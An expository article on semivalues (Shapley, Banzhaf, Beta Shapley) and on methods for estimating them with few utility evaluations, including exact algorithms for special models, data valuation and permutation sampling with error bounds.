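# Estimating Shapley, Banzhaf and other semivalues with a limited number of utility evaluations

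## Semivalues and the cost of computing them

A semivalue measures how much one member of a group contributes to what the group achieves. Semivalues come from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can act together, and the best known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A player's semivalue is a weighted average, over every group the player could join, of how much the group's worth changes when the player joins. Political scientists use semivalues to measure the power of voters, and network researchers use them to rank nodes. In machine learning, semivalues assign credit for a model's accuracy to its training examples, or credit for a single prediction to the inputs.

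The number of groups doubles with every extra player, and in many applications computing even one group's worth takes substantial work. So people usually compute the worths of only some groups and estimate the semivalues from those. How accurate the estimate can be for a fixed amount of work is partly a question of statistics and partly one of design. Most recent research on it comes from machine learning, where a group's worth often takes a lot of work to compute.

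### Players, coalitions and worth

A cooperative game consists of n players and a function U that assigns a number U(S), its worth, to every coalition S. A coalition is any set of players, including the empty set ∅. Machine learning researchers call U the utility function. Game theorists call it the characteristic function and usually require that U(∅) = 0, as Szczepański (2015) does in *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*. This requirement does not affect semivalues, because they depend only on differences between worths.

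Computing U(S) for one coalition S is one utility evaluation. Researchers measure computation in utility evaluations because the rest of the arithmetic usually takes little time by comparison. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that lacks i is U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S), which takes two evaluations if neither value is already known.

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose three data sets are available for training a classifier, and U(S) is the number of percentage points by which the classifier beats guessing after it has trained on the data sets in S. The players are the data sets, and the worths are these:

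| Coalition | ∅ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 36 |

Data set 3 is useless alone and adds nothing to data set 2, yet it adds 6 points to data set 1 and 18 to the other two together. What it deserves depends on which of these situations one cares about. Sorting the marginal contributions by the size of the coalition that a player joins gives:

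| Player | Joins nobody | Joins one other | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 and 18, average 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 and 6, average 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 and 0, average 3 | 18 |

Every semivalue of this game is a weighted average along the rows of that table, with the same weights for each row.

### The formula and its weights

In general, the semivalue of player i is

φ_i = Σ p_s · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

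where the sum runs over all coalitions S that lack i, and s = |S| + 1 is the size of the coalition once i has joined. The weights come from a probability measure μ on the interval from 0 to 1, which is to say from some rule for drawing a random number t in that interval:

p_s = ∫ t^(s−1) · (1−t)^(n−s) dμ(t).

The integrand is the probability that a particular set of s − 1 other players joins, and the remaining n − s stay out, when each joins independently with probability t. The semivalue is therefore the expected amount that player i adds to a random coalition, formed by drawing t from μ and then letting each other player join independently with probability t.

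The weight p_s applies to one coalition, and there are far more coalitions of middling size than of extreme size, so a list of the p_s says little about where a semivalue puts its emphasis. The size weight does that better:

m_s = C(n−1, s−1) · p_s.

Here C(n−1, s−1) is the number of coalitions of s − 1 players that i could join. The m_s sum to 1, and each m_s is the share of the total weight on coalitions of that size.

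Different measures give different semivalues. The Shapley value uses the uniform measure on t, and all its size weights equal 1/n. The weighted Banzhaf value puts the whole measure on a single number w, so each other player joins with probability w. Its size weights are the binomial probabilities of s − 1 successes in n − 1 trials, so game theorists also call these values binomial semivalues. Setting w = 0.5 gives the Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed as an index of voting power. It weights every coalition equally, with p_s = 1/2^(n−1).

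The third group is more recent. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, let t follow a beta distribution, with a density proportional to t^(b−1) · (1−t)^(a−1). The notation is Beta(a,b), and readers who know the distribution from statistics should note that the parameters stand in the reverse of the usual order. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value. Raising a pulls t toward 0 and so shifts weight to small coalitions, while raising b shifts it to large ones. The integral has a closed form, which in terms of size weights reads

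m_s = C(n−1, s−1) · [b(b+1)…(b+s−2)] · [a(a+1)…(a+n−s−1)] / [(a+b)(a+b+1)…(a+b+n−2)],

where an empty product counts as 1. (Kwon and Zou scale their weights to sum to n, so one has to divide theirs by n.) For three players and Beta(4,1), the first size weight is (4 · 5)/(5 · 6) = 2/3.

Applied to the rows of the example, the three best-known choices give:

| Semivalue | m_1, m_2, m_3 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Sum |
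|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 19 | 10 | 7 | 36 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| Beta(4,1) | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 14 | 6.8 | 2 | 22.8 |

For instance, the Shapley value of data set 1 is (12 + 15 + 30)/3 = 19. All three semivalues rank the data sets in the same order, but data set 1 is worth less than three times as much as data set 3 under Shapley and seven times as much under Beta(4,1), which gives almost no weight to the large gain that data set 3 brings when it comes last.

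The size weights differ little with three players but a great deal with 100. With 100 players, the Shapley value gives each coalition size exactly 1 percent of the weight. The Banzhaf value gives about 95 percent of its weight to coalitions of 40 to 59 other players and practically none to very small or very large ones. Beta(4,1) gives 4/103, or 3.9 percent, to the empty coalition. Its average coalition has about 20 members, compared with about 50 for the other two. An estimator that allocates its evaluations well across sizes for one of these semivalues may allocate them badly for another.

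### The axioms

*Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) characterizes semivalues as the ways of valuing players that satisfy the four axioms left when efficiency is dropped from those defining the Shapley value. Linearity means that adding two games adds their values, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its values by that constant. Symmetry means that renumbering the players only renumbers their values. Monotonicity means that if no coalition ever loses worth by gaining a member, no player has a negative value. The projection axiom means that if players don't interact, so that each coalition is worth the sum of its members' separate worths, each player's value is that player's separate worth.

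Dubey and colleagues proved that the rules with these four properties are exactly those given by the formula above, one for each probability measure μ. All of these rules give zero to a player who never adds anything.

Efficiency requires the values to add up to U(all players) − U(∅), the entire gain. Only the uniform measure satisfies it for every game. In the example, the Shapley values sum to 36, the worth of the three data sets together, and the other semivalues sum to less. Efficiency matters for splitting money, but Dubey and colleagues were concerned with the prospect of occupying a given role in a game, which doesn't require a fixed total. Kwon and Zou point out that someone looking for bad training examples wants the ranking of the values, and multiplying all the values by a positive constant changes their sum but not their ranking.

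If the number of players is fixed, any non-negative weights p_s satisfy the four axioms, provided the corresponding m_s sum to 1. In the three-player game, one could put all the weight on the middle column and get the values 15, 6 and 3. No measure μ produces those weights. The theorem excludes them because it also requires consistency across games of different sizes. Adding a fourth player who contributes nothing should leave the first three values unchanged, so each weight p_s for n players must equal p_s + p_(s+1) for n + 1 players.

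Terminology varies between papers. *One Sample Fits All* (Li and Yu, 2024) uses "probabilistic value" for any rule whose weights are non-negative and depend only on coalition size, and reserves "semivalue" for rules whose weights come from a measure. Others, such as *The Prediction value* (2013), use "probabilistic value" more broadly, to include rules that need not treat players symmetrically. Kwon and Zou do not include monotonicity in their axioms, so their general theorem permits negative weights. The Shapley, weighted Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values are semivalues under all these definitions.

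### Why exact computation takes 2^n evaluations

Rearranging the formula shows that U(S) is added to the value of every member of S with weight p_s, where s is now the size of S itself, and subtracted from the value of every non-member with weight p_(s+1). Changing one worth therefore changes every player's value. In the example, raising U(1,3) from 18 to 24 changes the Shapley values from (19, 10, 7) to (20, 8, 8). Someone who has not evaluated that coalition cannot know which values are right without other information about the game.

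If a semivalue's measure has any weight strictly between 0 and 1, every p_s is positive, so computing exact values requires the worth of all 2^n coalitions when nothing is known about the game in advance. Only semivalues whose measure lies entirely on the endpoints 0 and 1 need fewer evaluations. For example, a measure concentrated on 1 gives the leave-one-out value, the drop in worth when one player leaves the full set, and computing it for all players takes n + 1 evaluations.

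With 10 players, there are 2^10 = 1,024 coalitions to evaluate. With 24 there are 16,777,216, and with 100 there are about 1.27 × 10^30. At one evaluation per second, these would take 17 minutes, 194 days and about 4 × 10^22 years.

One second per evaluation is optimistic for many games. When the players are training examples, U(S) is typically the performance of a model after training on S, so each evaluation requires a complete training run. Li and Yu tested estimators on a game of this kind with only 24 players, which were images of clothing used to train LeNet, a small image-recognition network. Computing the exact values for even that game takes nearly 17 million training runs. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same examples can give different worths. The estimator in *Data Banzhaf* (2022) works from such noisy worths.

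When the players are the input features of a trained model, no retraining is necessary. U(S) is then usually the model's expected prediction given the features in S, with the others treated as missing, as Li, Yu and Low (2026) describe in *Adalina*. Finding that expectation generally means filling in the missing features with many plausible values and averaging the model's outputs. With 100 fillings, one utility evaluation takes 100 predictions, which may require little compute for a small model but a lot for a large one.

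Without randomness, even an approximate answer takes exponentially many queries in the worst case, however the algorithm chooses its coalitions. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Approximating power indices* using voting games, where every coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. In their example, one voter matters only when joining exactly half of the n other voters, and only for half of the possible groups of that size. This voter's Banzhaf value is on the order of 1/√n. A deterministic algorithm that checks too few of these groups may see only losing coalitions, and then it cannot distinguish this game from one where the voter never matters. With 24 other voters, it needs at least 1,352,078 queries to tell the two games apart, and this number grows nearly as fast as 2^n.

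An algorithm that draws coalitions at random does much better, because a game fixed in advance can't be designed around the coalitions the algorithm will skip, but its answer is random.

All the semivalues of a game together depend on only n² − n + 1 independent quantities (Fried, 2026, *What Semivalues Cannot See*). For 24 players, that is 553 quantities, compared with more than 16 million worths. With four or more players, different games can therefore have identical semivalues. For example, suppose every coalition gains 1 if it contains players a and b and another 1 if it contains c and d, but loses 1 if it contains a and c and another 1 if it contains b and d. No player's semivalues change. Each of the 553 quantities is still a sum over an enormous number of coalitions, but random samples are good at estimating sums.

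### Measuring the error of an estimate

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible random draws equals the true value. In the example, player 1's Banzhaf value is 18. One estimator draws one of the four coalitions of the other players uniformly at random and uses player 1's marginal contribution to it as the estimate. The estimate is 12, 12, 18 or 30 with equal chances. These average 18, so the estimator is unbiased, even though three of the four draws give an estimate that is off by 6 or 12.

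Variance measures that scatter as the average squared distance between the estimate and its mean. Here it is (36 + 36 + 0 + 144)/4 = 54. Averaging k independent draws divides the variance by k.

The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. An estimator that always reports player 1's contribution to the empty coalition, which is 12, has no variance and a bias of −6, so its mean squared error is 36. That is lower than the 54 for a single random draw but higher than the 27 for the average of two. A biased estimator can therefore have the lower error, and Li and colleagues observe that biased estimators of semivalues often do markedly better in experiments than unbiased ones. For a list of values, the mean squared error is the sum over the players. One random draw for each player in the example gives 54 + 27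 + 54 = 135.

Many papers report the relative error, which is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true vectors of values, divided by the Euclidean norm of the true vector. For example, the Banzhaf values (18, 9, 6) have norm 21, and the estimate (20, 10, 8) is at distance 3 from them, so its relative error is 3/21 = 1/7. Averaging the relative error over checkpoints as the budget grows gives the area under the convergence curve, a common score for comparing estimators.

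These figures describe typical performance, whereas a guarantee limits the probability of a large error. An estimate is an (ε, δ)-approximation if its distance from the true values is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most the mean squared error divided by ε². Averaging 300 draws per player is enough to get within 3 of the true Banzhaf values in the example with at least 95 percent probability, because 135/(300 · 9) = 0.05. That takes 1,800 evaluations, while evaluating all eight coalitions would give the exact values. Sampling saves evaluations only when 2^n is large.

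Distance can also mean the largest error for any single player. *Data Banzhaf* points out that if this error is at most ε, the estimates correctly order any two players whose true values differ by more than 2ε.

With Chebyshev's inequality, cutting δ to a tenth multiplies the required number of draws by ten. Hoeffding's inequality gives a better rate when the draws are independent and the worths lie in a known range. For one voter in a voting game, Bachrach and colleagues showed that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) sampled coalitions are enough, regardless of the number of voters. With ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738 coalitions, compared with 2,000 under Chebyshev. Cutting δ to 0.005 raises these to 1,199 and 20,000. At the modest accuracy of ε = δ = 0.05, fewer than a thousand random samples, each requiring two evaluations, are enough even for the game in which every deterministic algorithm needs at least a million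 queries.

Query complexity is the number of utility evaluations that suffices for an (ε, δ)-approximation. It is usually stated up to a constant factor and for all utility functions with values in a given range. For the Banzhaf values of all n players at once, *Data Banzhaf* proves a bound proportional to (n/ε²) · log(n/δ). Halving ε quadruples this bound, and doubling n slightly more than doubles it.

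Such bounds hold for the worst game in the class. Li and colleagues note that the worst cases are typically functions that jump between the two extremes of their range, which most models don't do. The bounds were loose in simulations by Bachrach and colleagues, who ran their method 10,000 times on each of a set of random voting games with 10 to 13 players. In a 10-player game where they asked for errors below 0.025 in all but 2.5 percent of cases, the average error was 0.005 and the failure rate was 0.04 percent. In a 12-player game with ε = δ = 0.05, the failure rate was still only 3.3 percent with a quarter of the prescribed samples. The games were small and all of one type, so the factor of four may not carry over to other settings.

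## Before sampling: choosing the value, counting the budget and looking for an exact method

The choice of semivalue determines which coalition sizes count, and so which coalitions are worth evaluating. With 100 players, Beta(4,1) and the weighted Banzhaf value with w = 0.2 both give weight to coalitions that have about 20 other members on average, but the standard deviation is 17 members for Beta(4,1) and only 4 for the Banzhaf value. A weighted Banzhaf value therefore suits someone who cares about coalitions of roughly one size, and the Shapley value suits someone with no particular size in mind.

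Small coalitions may have no naturally defined worth. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of an ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 training records. With fewer than 100 records the regression has no unique solution, so the analyst has to choose a rule for those coalitions, such as fitting a regularized regression or giving them the worth of the empty set. In this example, such coalitions carry 10 percent of the weight in the Shapley value and 34 percent in Beta(4,1), but practically none in the Banzhaf value. Diehl and Wilson show that reasonable rules can lead to quite different values. Some software applies such a rule by default. For example, the data valuation package OpenDataVal ignores coalitions of fewer than five points unless the user changes the setting.

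The choice of value also depends on whether players might merge, as when two companies in a joint training project start acting as one. The Banzhaf value of a merged pair always equals the sum of its members' values. No other probabilistic value has this property, called 2-efficiency, according to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025). In the example with three data sets, data sets 1 and 2 have Banzhaf values of 18 and 9, and as a single player they get 27. Their Shapley values add up to 29, but the merged player's Shapley value is 27, so under the Shapley value they would lose by merging.

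### When training is random

Random differences between training runs can scramble the ranking of the players. For *Data Banzhaf*, Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia valued small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.001 for the leave-one-out value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. One remedy is to define U(S) as the average over many training runs, but with ten runs per coalition the same computation covers only a tenth as many coalitions.

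Wang and Jia explain the difference between the values with what they call the safety margin. Suppose player i beats player j by at least τ at every coalition size, meaning that for each k from 0 to n − 2, the average of U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j}) over all coalitions S of k other players is at least τ. Every semivalue then ranks i above j. Now add an error to each of the 2^n worths. A semivalue's safety margin is the Euclidean length of the shortest error vector that can undo its ranking of at least one such pair in at least one game.

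The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, 2^(n/2−1) times that of the leave-one-out value. With 24 players, this factor is 2,048, compared with only about 16 for the Shapley value. The difference between two players' values is a weighted sum of worths, and the weights have the same total for every semivalue. An adversary with a given total error does the most damage by concentrating it on the coalitions with the largest weights. The Banzhaf value has the largest margin because its weights are equal, so the adversary gains nothing by concentrating the error.

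The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with n, but the length of the error vector grows just as fast. It is about σ · 2^(n/2) if each of the 2^n worths has an error of typical size σ. The theorem therefore guarantees that the Banzhaf ranking survives any errors, even adversarial ones, whose root mean square over all 2^n worths is below τ/2. If every single error is below τ/2, every semivalue keeps its ranking. The Banzhaf value's advantage is that it withstands large errors in a few worths, such as those of single players, to which the Shapley value gives much more weight. Real training noise is not adversarial, though, and independent errors largely cancel in an average over many coalitions. The theorem also concerns values computed exactly from all 2^n worths, whereas an estimate from T evaluations averages only T errors.

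Weida Li and Yaoliang Yu objected that the best choice depends on what the noise looks like. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, model the noise with a random pair of numbers for each player, one that applies when the player is absent and one when the player is present. The noise in U(S) is the product of the n numbers that apply. The pairs are independent and share the same covariance matrix, with variance σ₁₁ for absence, variance σ₂₂ for presence, and covariance σ₁₂. Li and Yu call a semivalue robust if the entropy of the resulting list of values, a measure of how widely it scatters, is low in the worst case. If σ₁₂ is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

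w = (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂).

Equal variances give w = 0.5, the Banzhaf value. If a player's presence makes the worth noisier, w falls below 0.5 and smaller coalitions get more weight. For example, w is 0.25 when σ₁₂ = 0, σ₁₁ = 0.5 and σ₂₂ = 1.5.

Li and Yu tested the formula on real training noise in two games of ten players and found that the predicted values of w were the most consistent. The test was not very demanding, since the formula predicted w = 0.53 in both games, close to the Banzhaf value. It also required estimating the noise in all 1,024 worths, which nobody can do for a large game. In larger experiments with 1,000 or 2,000 training points, they tried 21 values of w instead. Across the 20 data sets in their tables, the Banzhaf value gave the most consistent ranking on only one, and the best w ranged from 0 to 0.85. For finding training examples with wrong labels, w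 = 0.05 did best on 13 of the 20.

The design of these comparisons favors weighted Banzhaf values in two ways. Li and Yu compared the best of 21 weighted Banzhaf values, picked after seeing the results, with single semivalues. They also used a different estimator for each family of values, so some of the Shapley value's inconsistency may be sampling error. Consistency alone is a poor reason to choose a value. On one data set the most consistent choice was w = 0, with a rank correlation of 0.997, but that value is U({i}) − U(∅), which involves only models trained on a single example. Despite its stability, the Banzhaf value was best at finding wrong labels on only 6 of Wang and Jia's 13 data sets.

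Li and Yu concluded that no semivalue is best everywhere and that choosing w in advance is an open problem. If the values will be used for a task with a measurable result, one can try several semivalues and keep the one that gives the best result. Some estimators can compute them all from the same sample.

### What counts as an evaluation

Researchers state budgets either in total or per player. For the 24-player clothing game in *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu allowed 20,000 evaluations per player, or 480,000 in total, which is 2.9 percent of the number of coalitions. Their 2023 experiments used 400,000 evaluations in total, but with 1,000 players that is only 400 each.

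In a game this small, a sample can contain many repeated coalitions. Uniform sampling from all 2^24 coalitions suits the Banzhaf value, and only about 7,000 of 480,000 such draws repeat an earlier one. For the Shapley value, it is natural to draw a size uniformly from 0 to 24 and then a coalition of that size. About 182,000 of the 480,000 draws, or 38 percent, are then repeats, because some sizes have few coalitions, such as 24 of one player and 276 of two. A program that stores every worth it has computed does not need to evaluate repeats again, so T should count distinct coalitions. Comparisons between estimators can mislead if one program stores worths and another does not.

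Storing worths is less clearly right when they are noisy. Reusing a stored worth repeats the same error in the estimate, while evaluating the coalition again would help to average the error out. In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu fixed the random seed inside the utility function, so that every coalition had a single definite worth. This gives a clean test of estimators, but the resulting values are specific to that seed.

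One can evaluate the smallest and largest coalitions once each instead of sampling them repeatedly. The estimators in *One Sample Fits All* start by evaluating every coalition of size 0, 1, n − 1 or n, which takes 2n + 2 evaluations. This gives each player's exact marginal contribution to the empty coalition and to the coalition of all other players. These two contributions carry 2/n of the weight in the Shapley value but almost none in the Banzhaf value. For the Banzhaf value, the 2n + 2 evaluations are not worthwhile, since they would use about a fifth of a budget of 10 evaluations per player.

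It can be worth evaluating every coalition at several sizes. In the 24-player example, the sampler that draws sizes uniformly visits each size about 19,200 times. Sizes 0 to 3 and 21 to 24 contain only 4,650 coalitions in total, so evaluating each once replaces 153,600 draws and leaves no sampling error at those sizes. *A Turvey-Shapley Value Method for Distribution Network Cost Allocation* (2019), which concerns how to divide an electricity network's costs among its customers, enumerates every size that has at most 10,000 coalitions and samples from the others. It uses a small pilot sample at each sampled size to estimate how much the marginal contributions vary, and so how many draws to make.

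If the budget covers all 2^n evaluations, sampling is unnecessary. Ten thousand evaluations are enough for 13 players and a million for 19. For the electricity network, where each evaluation is a quick cost calculation, full enumeration worked well with fewer than 20 players but became slow and ran short of memory above 25.

### Games with fast exact algorithms

Some larger games have enough structure to be solved exactly without enumerating every coalition. The most widely used case is the decision tree, a model that tests one input feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. In the path-dependent game, the players are the features, and U(S) is computed by following the input through the tree. Where the tree tests a feature in S, the calculation follows the branch that matches the input. Everywhere else, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted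 by the share of training examples that went each way.

Suppose a leaf with value 12 sits behind a question about feature A, then one about feature B. Half of the training examples passed the first question, a quarter of those passed the second, and the input to be explained passes both. The leaf contributes 12 · ½ · ¼ = 1.5 if both features are missing, 3 if only A is known, 6 if only B is known, and 12 if both are known. So A adds 1.5 when B is missing and 6 when B is known. If B is known with probability w, A adds 1.5 + 4.5w on average, which is A's weighted Banzhaf value. Averaging this over all w from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 3.75. For a longer path, the formula is a higher-degree polynomial in w. The values for a whole model are sums over its leaves.

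The average over w can be computed from a few values of w, because Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, gets the exact integral of a polynomial from a few well-chosen points. If no path involves more than d different features, d/2 points (rounded up) are enough. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found that in practice eight points reach the limit of single-precision arithmetic even for very deep trees. On 12 benchmark models, their program ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the established algorithm, TreeSHAP, on ordinary processors. XGBoost, a popular library for models built from many trees, has adopted it. The same approach works for other semivalues, since each is an average of weighted Banzhaf values. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, compute weighted Banzhaf values in time proportional to the number of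 leaves and use them to obtain every Beta Shapley value with whole-number parameters.

Rounding can make an exact formula give wrong numbers on a computer. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) introduced an algorithm whose running time grows with tree depth rather than depth squared, but Li, Yu and Low measured rounding errors in it up to 10^15 times as large as in theirs. The values also depend on which game the algorithm solves. TreeSHAP has a path-dependent version and an interventional version, which fills in missing features from a set of reference examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions give different values whenever features are correlated. Path-dependent values can even differ between two trees that always make the same predictions.

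Nearest-neighbor models also have fast exact algorithms. Such a model predicts from the K training points closest to the query, and the players are the training points. With K = 1, the i-th closest point changes the prediction only if all i − 1 closer points are missing. This has probability (1 − w)^(i−1) under a weighted Banzhaf value and 1/i under the Shapley value, so there is no need to enumerate coalitions. For any K, if all neighbors count equally, computing the exact Shapley values of all n points takes time proportional to n log n.

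Exact computation is harder when closer neighbors count for more, because the prediction is then a weighted average whose denominator changes with the coalition. Until recently, the best exact method for regression took time proportional to n^K. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) rounds the weights to W levels and groups all sets of neighbors with the same total weight. Sets in a group share a denominator, so the method can add up their squared errors without listing the sets. After sorting the points by distance, it takes time proportional to W · K² · n. With 100,000 points and K = 5, it took 8.5 seconds per query.

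Lyu and Peng also ran a sampling method for as long as the exact algorithm took and compared the two rankings. With ten validation queries, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.93 for 150 training points but only 0.34 for 100,000. This is a good reason to look for an exact algorithm first, but this one applies only to nearest-neighbor models. People often run nearest neighbors on features from a large pretrained network and use the exact values as a stand-in for the values in another model, but these are the values of a different cooperative game. Whether a fast exact algorithm exists can also depend on details such as the error measure. Lyu and Peng proved that with the absolute error instead of the squared error, the exact problem is #P-hard in general, so a fast algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

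*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists further models with exact Shapley algorithms, among them linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

### Sums of unanimity games

A unanimity game pays 1 if a coalition contains every member of some set R and 0 otherwise. A sum-of-unanimity game adds up many of these, with a weight ω_R for each set R. One can think of a list of jobs, each of which needs a particular team and pays a fixed amount. A player in R adds ω_R exactly when all the other members of R are already there. If each joins with probability t, this happens with probability t^(r−1), where r is the size of R. The semivalue of player i is therefore

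φ_i = Σ ω_R · c_r, summed over the sets R that contain i,

where c_r is the average of t^(r−1) under the semivalue's measure. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives c_r as 1/r for the Shapley value, w^(r−1) for the weighted Banzhaf value and B(a, b+r−1)/B(a, b) for Beta(a,b), where B is the beta function.

The example with three data sets is a game of this kind. The worth of a coalition is the sum of the amounts assigned to the subsets it contains, which are 12 for {1}, 6 for {2}, 6 for {1, 3} and 12 for {1, 2, 3}. Data set 3 therefore has Shapley value 6/2 + 12/3 = 7 and Banzhaf value 6/2 + 12/4 = 6, as before. For Beta(4,1), c_2 = 1/5 and c_3 = 1/15, so its value is 6/5 + 12/15 = 2.

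Every game with U(∅) = 0 has a unique description of this kind if negative weights are allowed. The closed form saves work only if the list of sets is short and known in advance, because finding the sets generally requires all 2^n worths. Researchers who test estimators can write the list themselves, which gives them exact values to compare with in games of hundreds of players.

### When the players are whole data sets

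Suppose n hospitals consider pooling their records to train a model, and each wants to know what its records are worth to the rest. Each player is now an entire data set. For most models, there is no shortcut for computing these values exactly, but the result of combining data sets becomes fairly predictable when there are many of them.

Under the Shapley value, the number of other owners in a random coalition is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. With many owners, the number of pooled records is therefore spread almost evenly between zero and the total. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) uses this to sample records directly instead of sampling coalitions. For each k from 0 to n − 1, it draws k · μ records at random from everybody else's data, where μ is the average size of the others' data sets, and measures how much the model improves when owner i's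 records are added. The estimate is the average of these n improvements. Each k requires two trainings, so valuing all n owners takes about 2n² trainings.

The estimate is biased, and the bias depends on how unequal the data sets are. In the simplest setting, all records come from the same distribution, and a coalition's worth depends only on how many records it has. If the others' data sets are all the same size, the estimate is exactly the Shapley value. Otherwise, if worth rises smoothly with the number of records and levels off, the error is at most

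κ · [σ² · (1 + ln(n−1)) + ζ] / [(n−1) · μ²],

where σ² is the variance of the others' data set sizes, ζ grows with the most extreme sizes, and κ is a constant that depends on the worth function. The bound shrinks as owners are added but is large if a few owners have far more data than the rest.

Garrido-Lucero and colleagues compared DU-Shapley with averages of n randomly drawn marginal contributions per owner on six data sets, which they split unevenly among 10 or 20 owners. On a bank's data with 20 owners, the mean squared error was 0.004 for DU-Shapley, 0.06 for plain sampling and 0.04 for sampling with paired draws. The gap was much smaller on another data set, where the errors were 0.0007 and 0.001. Sampling has a large variance with only 20 draws per owner, so this budget favors a biased method. More draws would keep reducing the sampling error, whereas the bias of DU-Shapley would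 remain.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study what happens to one owner's Shapley value as more and more owners join. They describe each record by a list of numerical features and assume that a coalition's worth is a smooth function of the average features of its pooled records. The other owners are independent draws from one population. Adding owner i's n_i records to k other data sets of average size μ shifts the pooled average by a fraction of about n_i/(kμ) toward owner i's own average. To a first approximation, worth changes in proportion to this shift. Averaging over all k gives the leading term

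Θ_i = c_i · (n_i/μ) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) / n.

The number c_i measures how much the worth would rise, at the population's current average, per unit of movement toward owner i's data. It is zero for an owner whose data look like everyone else's, so the leading term gives no useful information about that owner's value.

Tamine and colleagues prove that the average gap between the Shapley value and Θ_i is at most proportional to 1/n. The value is proportional to (ln n)/n when c_i is not zero, so the relative error falls only like 1/ln n, and going from 50 to 3,500 owners about halves it. The result also assumes that worth depends only on the mix of data, so that doubling every data set changes nothing, whereas DU-Shapley's simplest case assumes that worth depends only on the amount. Both assumptions are restrictive, because the worth of real models usually depends on both mix and amount.

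In a simulation with 50 to 3,500 owners, DU-Shapley and two sampling methods all came closer to the leading term as n grew. Tamine and colleagues built the simulation so that the fixed owner's data were unusual in exactly the direction that affected worth. They also knew the population averages that Θ_i requires, which a practitioner would have to estimate. Tamine and colleagues leave the resulting error to future work.

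In their analysis, the values shrink as owners join, so an error that looks small in absolute terms may be as large as the value itself. A worst-case bound shows that the relative error of an average of random marginal contributions goes to zero if their number grows faster than n²/(ln n)², where n is the number of owners. With 1,000 owners, that expression is about 21,000 per owner. In the simulation, the sampling error fell faster than this bound suggests, because adding one owner to a large coalition changes its utility only slightly, so most marginal contributions were small and varied little.

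## Sampling marginal contributions

The most direct way to estimate a semivalue is to average randomly drawn marginal contributions. For the Shapley value, one can put the players in a random order and add them one at a time. Each player is equally likely to have any number of players ahead, from 0 to n − 1, and all sets of a given size are equally likely to be the ones ahead. The Shapley value weights sets in the same way, so a player's average marginal contribution over all possible orders is that player's Shapley value.

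Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada used this fact to build an estimator in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Their method, usually called permutation sampling, draws k random orders and averages each player's k contributions. The first order takes n + 1 evaluations, and each later one takes at most n − 1 because the values of the empty and full coalitions are already known.

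Two orders of the three data sets from the earlier example give:

| Order of joining | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 36 |
| Average | 21 | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Shapley value | 19 | 10 | 7 | 36 |

In the first order, data set 2 raises the worth from 0 to 6, data set 3 leaves it at 6, and data set 1 raises it to 36. The contributions in any order add up to U(all players) − U(∅), so the estimates always have the right sum and their errors (here 2, 2 and −4) add up to zero. The relative error is 0.22. This is lucky, because the mean squared error of a single order is 162, so two orders would typically miss by about √(162/2) = 9 instead of 4.9.

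### How many evaluations are enough

Suppose all worths lie between −u and u. A marginal contribution then lies between −2u and 2u, and Hoeffding's inequality for the average of k independent draws gives

P(|estimate − φ_i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−kε² / (8u²)).

For one player, (8u²/ε²) · ln(2/δ) draws are therefore enough.

Li and Yu (2024), in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, extend the argument to all n players. If every player's error is below ε/√n, the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true vectors is below ε. The probability that at least one of the n errors is too large is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, which is 2n · exp(−kε² / (8nu²)). This is at most δ if

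k ≥ (8nu²/ε²) · ln(2n/δ).

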